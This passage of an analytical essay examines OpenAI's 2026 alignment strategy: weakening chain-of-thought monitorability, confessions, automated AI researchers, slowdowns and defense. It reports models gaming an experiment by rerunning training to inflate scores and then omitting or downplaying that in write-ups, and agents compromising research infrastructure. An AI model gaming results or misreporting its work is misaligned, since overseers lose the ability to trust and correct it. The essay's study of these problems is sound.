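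In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that it needed ways of auditing alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Pachocki's essay, published three days later, said OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing".

He gives three reasons:

- *Reasoning mixes with communication.* Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the private reasoning.
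- *Models can control their reasoning better.* They are improving at thinking about their own reasoning process and manipulating it.
- *Models need less written reasoning.* Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they do not write out their thoughts at all.

In March, Pachocki said he wanted models to talk to users while they work, which he described as the long-term replacement for summaries. OpenAI has to train those messages to be helpful and harmless. If the model does some of its reasoning in them, the training also affects that reasoning, so the feature may add to the problem that hiding the reasoning was meant to prevent.

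The other two changes weaken the conditions that Korbak thought made monitoring possible. Both could happen even if OpenAI followed its rule perfectly. When Pachocki called the method "somewhat fragile" on the livestream, he was talking about the restraint that developers need to show, which cannot stop a model from getting better at doing arithmetic or planning without writing out the steps.

Other companies' models can also control their reasoning. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all the models current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. Developers can evidently lose some of their ability to monitor a model before they can detect the loss.

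### Causes that Pachocki leaves out

Critics point to a design decision as a possible cause. A TechCrunch report citing The Information, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), said Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth". A network of this kind generally passes its internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next word, so it can do more thinking without writing anything down.

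Before the model's release, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Red Alert* (2026) that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He was writing just after the Hugging Face incident, which better monitoring might have prevented. OpenAI has since extended monitoring for misaligned behavior to all uses of Astra that involve tools, which it says takes significant compute. This answers part of the objection, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought has less evidence when more of the reasoning happens elsewhere.

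Pachocki's essay attributes models' growing ability without written reasoning to better pretraining and does not discuss architecture. Which of the two is the cause matters for who is responsible. Every developer pursues better pretraining, and lower monitorability would be a side effect. Moving computation out of the text by changing the architecture is the kind of decision that the 2025 position paper recommended developers weigh carefully. Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much each contributes, because both would produce a model that achieves more with less writing.

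In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that the position paper Pachocki coauthored also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI reported a decline in Astra's monitorability when it launched the model. According to Constantin, the European Union's code of practice makes the reporting that the paper requested a filing to the EU's AI Office, and Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Such a race could start if hidden reasoning made models cheaper or more capable, because a company that kept its models' reasoning readable would fall behind.

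Redwood Research identifies two further causes, both of which can operate without anyone grading the reasoning:

- Developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of an older one. If the older model's reasoning has become less revealing, the new model may inherit the problem.
- Training on answers can spill over into the reasoning. A model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may start to sound agreeable in its chain of thought too.

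Redwood thinks either could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading. It therefore warns companies and activists against putting too much weight on keeping graders away from the reasoning, because this alone may not keep it monitorable.

### Proposed repairs

Pachocki thinks the decline may be reversible. He wants OpenAI to better understand how its training objectives interact with each other and with the ways a model can use computing power while it works. The company might then be able to choose combinations that keep more of the reasoning in readable text.

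Pachocki also proposes combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, by training monitors at large scale with direct access to a network's internals. Such a monitor could in principle detect reasoning that the model never writes down. But it lacks the advantage he saw in the chain of thought, which is that people can read it. Developers would have to train the monitor on cases where they already know what the model was doing, then trust it to generalize to cases where they don't.

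His example is "confessions", in which a model gives its answer and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Developers reward this report only for honesty. Admitting a violation does not lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has less incentive to lie about it. Since the same network writes the answer and the report, the report can draw on information that never appeared in the chain of thought.

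Confessions differ from Pachocki's original idea because developers train them directly, whereas they leave the chain of thought alone. To reward honest confessions, developers need a way to recognize them, which they have only when they can check what the model did. In other cases, they depend on the model's honesty generalizing from the cases they could check. Monitoring was supposed to reduce the uncertainty about whether it does.

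## Automated alignment research, slowing down, and the comparison with Superalignment

Pachocki hopes that more powerful AI will help solve the alignment problem. In his essay, the first of OpenAI's three priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on that problem. The Superalignment team also wanted AI to help align later AI systems, but OpenAI has since set dates for building the automated researcher.

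Such a system could also help to build more capable models, which could do still better research. AI developers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Pachocki writes that, based on internal results, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI. He also thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but the company prioritizes RSI and automated alignment research because they feel more urgent.

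### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

In autumn 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Transcript Desk, Pachocki distinguishes the two by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its task has to be. An intern can try a particular technical idea or run an evaluation in a different way. A researcher could start from an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment", which Pachocki did not expect any system to manage in 2026.

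The two measures tend to go together. Pachocki pointed out that even if a year-long problem has a clear test of success, what to do on the first day is an open question. A system that works for longer has to make more decisions that nobody specified. With an intern, a person supplies the overall vision and recognizes which pieces of work fit together. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the 2028 target as a system of many agents, which Pachocki pictures as "a whole research lab in a data center".

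OpenAI expects automated research to benefit alignment because an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. If alignment and general AI progress are as intertwined as Pachocki believes, faster research should also bring more advances like RLHF. Leike gave another reason in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, alignment research would have to grow in proportion, and only machines could do it fast enough. But none of this ensures that alignment gains more than capabilities do, and Pachocki warns that alignment may not gain enough.

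### OpenAI's claim to have built the intern

On September 6, 2026, the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take an experienced researcher several days.

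By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 hours for every hour a person worked. Before June, people had worked more total hours than agents. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too.

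These figures measure activity. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these numbers, because the work that is hardest to automate limits the overall pace.

Agents also still depended on people. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since it defines an intern as working under direction, but a system that usually needs help with a day's work is far from running a research project alone.

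OpenAI admitted in the same post that it does not yet know how to get to full RSI safely with aligned systems. It said that, for now, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Outside tests of research ability

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new method, which is harder than an intern's work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on a specialized AI chip to develop a training technique. The group compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

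On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and left out gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups are a bigger worry for alignment than their scores. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and both recognized while working that this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its reruns entirely. Both also exaggerated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating rather than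 confusion, but they concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the same task, but its training data probably included the human paper. The model rebuilt part of the technique without mentioning where the idea came from. These results come from a single research problem. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

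METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether models could design new evaluations of AI, a skill that alignment research needs even more. Its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation design of newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

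OpenAI reported a similar gap in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to its September figures. Its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies and argues that most tests of automated research cover only narrow, verifiable tasks.

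AI may still be speeding up AI development considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate well. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

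Both findings can be true, since agents can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if they rarely have a good idea of their own. That combination is bad for Pachocki's plan because alignment research often depends on judging whether a score is meaningful, while much of capabilities research has a score to improve. He concedes that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

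### Whether anyone could trust an automated alignment researcher

A misaligned AI researcher could sabotage the research that people rely on to align its successors. Leike himself said in 2023 that such a system might persuade people that a technique works when it does not, and that it or its successors could gain power as a result. The Epoch write-ups suggest that a model could mislead people in this way without scheming. A model that has learned to produce impressive results may oversell an alignment method just as it oversells a training method.

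Another objection is that even an honest automated researcher would speed up capabilities. In 2023 Leike could answer that his team was not trying to train a system that was good at machine learning research, because he did not think this would particularly favor alignment over capabilities. He expected such systems to arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, and he did not want them to arrive sooner. His team's job was to make them trustworthy enough to use. OpenAI can no longer give this answer, because building the researcher is now its stated goal. Pachocki focuses on RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier of AI research, but this argument about competition does not address the objection.

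Leike's answer on trust relied partly on his view that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Picking a good smartphone, for example, is much easier than building one. But he also noted that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. The Epoch experiment supports both points. The reviewers caught the inflated claims, but they had to go through the models' work closely. They also had a human technique with a known score for comparison, and nobody has such a score for a method meant to keep a future model honest.

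His other answer was to take small steps. People align a model about as capable as the best alignment researchers, and it helps them align the next one, which is only somewhat more capable, so nobody has to align a vastly superhuman system directly. Leike said that people would look at all the results along the way, publish them and ask others whether they found them convincing. Automated tools would also monitor the system as it did its research.

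Small steps make each problem easier, but the risks add up. Suppose each new model has a 95% chance of being aligned well enough to help with the next. If the chances are independent, the probability that five steps in a row succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. People can improve these odds by noticing a failure and going back a step, so it matters a lot that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

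Pachocki's version of the stepwise approach is to build safety cases for increasingly capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He wants automated research to focus on the new methods and theories needed for these arguments, and he wants people to remain part of the process of improving AI.

His essay does not explain how they would do so. OpenAI's agents already run for three times as many hours as its researchers work, so people can hardly read everything the agents do. In 2023 the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, asked Leike whether people might lose touch if each had a million AI workers. Leike replied that his team was trying to solve this problem.

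### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Pachocki does not rely on automated research alone. He also wants developers to coordinate and slow down as needed, until they have enough confidence in alignment and monitoring. He believes that no lab has solved either well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". His essay combines several measures:

- OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if it needs to.
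- He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common among developers until they share the same safety bars.
- Commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, should develop into mandatory conditions for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.
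- Governments should make international coordination on AI development a top priority.

The later items matter because a company that stops alone may achieve little. In 2023 Leike said that if OpenAI stopped, its competitors might continue, and if they all promised to stop, new startups would appear. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would keep lowering the cost of training a more capable model.

OpenAI faces the same problem. Pachocki writes that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively, yet OpenAI works toward RSI to stay at the frontier. Each company has a reason to accelerate its research, even though he doubts that all of them should. Mandatory rules could reduce this pressure, because a company that slowed down to comply would not fall behind rivals under the same rules.

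### Defense as a reason to continue

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator intended. AI could also help people engineer pathogens. He wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures.

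Kahn calls this circular because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He also finds it somewhat at odds with Pachocki's support for slowing down.

The argument is not circular if other developers will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does. A company could then consistently want everyone to slow down together and try to keep up until they do. But the argument also depends on OpenAI's own models being safe, and they were the attackers in the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability can help defenders repair systems, but it can also help attackers break in.

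Part of Pachocki's case for defense also supports slowing down. He writes that there is currently a narrow window to tighten the security of critical systems with the best available models. That is a reason to get existing models to defenders, and the window would stay open longer if all developers trained new models more slowly. He warns that the need for defense must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he gives no rule for deciding when that need outweighs doubts about a model's alignment.

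### OpenAI's pause and its commitments

OpenAI's own example of restraint comes from the summer before the essay. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls. On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra after seeing early evidence of the model's hacking ability.

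The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the computing power used for it on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total used for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concluded that compute will naturally move to other uses when new controls appear, and that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where that compute goes. Moving work away from the most dangerous model can still make research safer. But a safety bar that restricts one model at a time may do little to slow a company down.

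OpenAI has committed to slowing down or stopping whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, which leaves the decision to the company. Its Preparedness Framework is more specific and sets Critical thresholds for self-improvement and cybersecurity. In June, METR (2026) judged that Sol did not meet the self-improvement threshold, though it did not consider its measurements of the model robust. When Astra met the cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI required stronger safeguards and then released the model.

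OpenAI also wants the law to require AI developers, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward RSI. It promised to keep reporting in the meantime, and the November follow-up is consistent with that. These commitments make its progress easier to see, but they do not give outsiders the power to stop a training run.

### Comparison with the 2023 plan

| | Superalignment, 2023 | Pachocki's plan, 2025–2026 |
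|---|---|---|
| Aim | Align superintelligence, starting with a roughly human-level researcher | Give models values that hold as they surpass people, and keep people involved in AI's self-improvement |
| Means of checking | Scalable oversight, automated interpretability and tests on deliberately misaligned models | Mainly chain-of-thought monitoring, with work on activation monitoring and confessions as it weakens |
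| Role of automated researchers | Make capable models trustworthy enough to do alignment research | Build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment |
| Resources | 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, over four years | No figure for alignment in Pachocki's essay |
| Organization | A dedicated team under Sutskever and Leike | Alignment as part of the core research program |
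| Deadline | Solve the problem by July 2027 | An intern by September 2026 and a researcher by March 2028, with no date for solving alignment |
| Stance on slowing | Argue for it if alignment falls behind | Withhold scaling alone if needed, and seek mandatory bars and international coordination |

Pachocki's plan keeps Superalignment's central idea of using AI to help align more capable AI, one step at a time. In both plans, measurement is the harder problem. Leike said in 2023 that he was much more worried about knowing precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, which is close to Pachocki's view. The proposals for outside control also have precedents, since Leike wanted external auditors to examine OpenAI's evidence and suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

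The biggest change is the order of events. Leike hoped to solve the alignment problem before anyone needed the solution, ideally far in advance. His team's deadline was eight months before March 2028, OpenAI's current target for its automated researcher. OpenAI now plans to build the researcher while it is still working on alignment. Its targets are for what the system can do, so it could meet them without knowing whether the system is aligned.

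Pachocki's essay also recommends slowing down, which Leike had treated as a contingency. Leike said the time to argue that "we should all chill out" would be if capabilities became really powerful while alignment methods were not ready. The essay describes a situation much like that.
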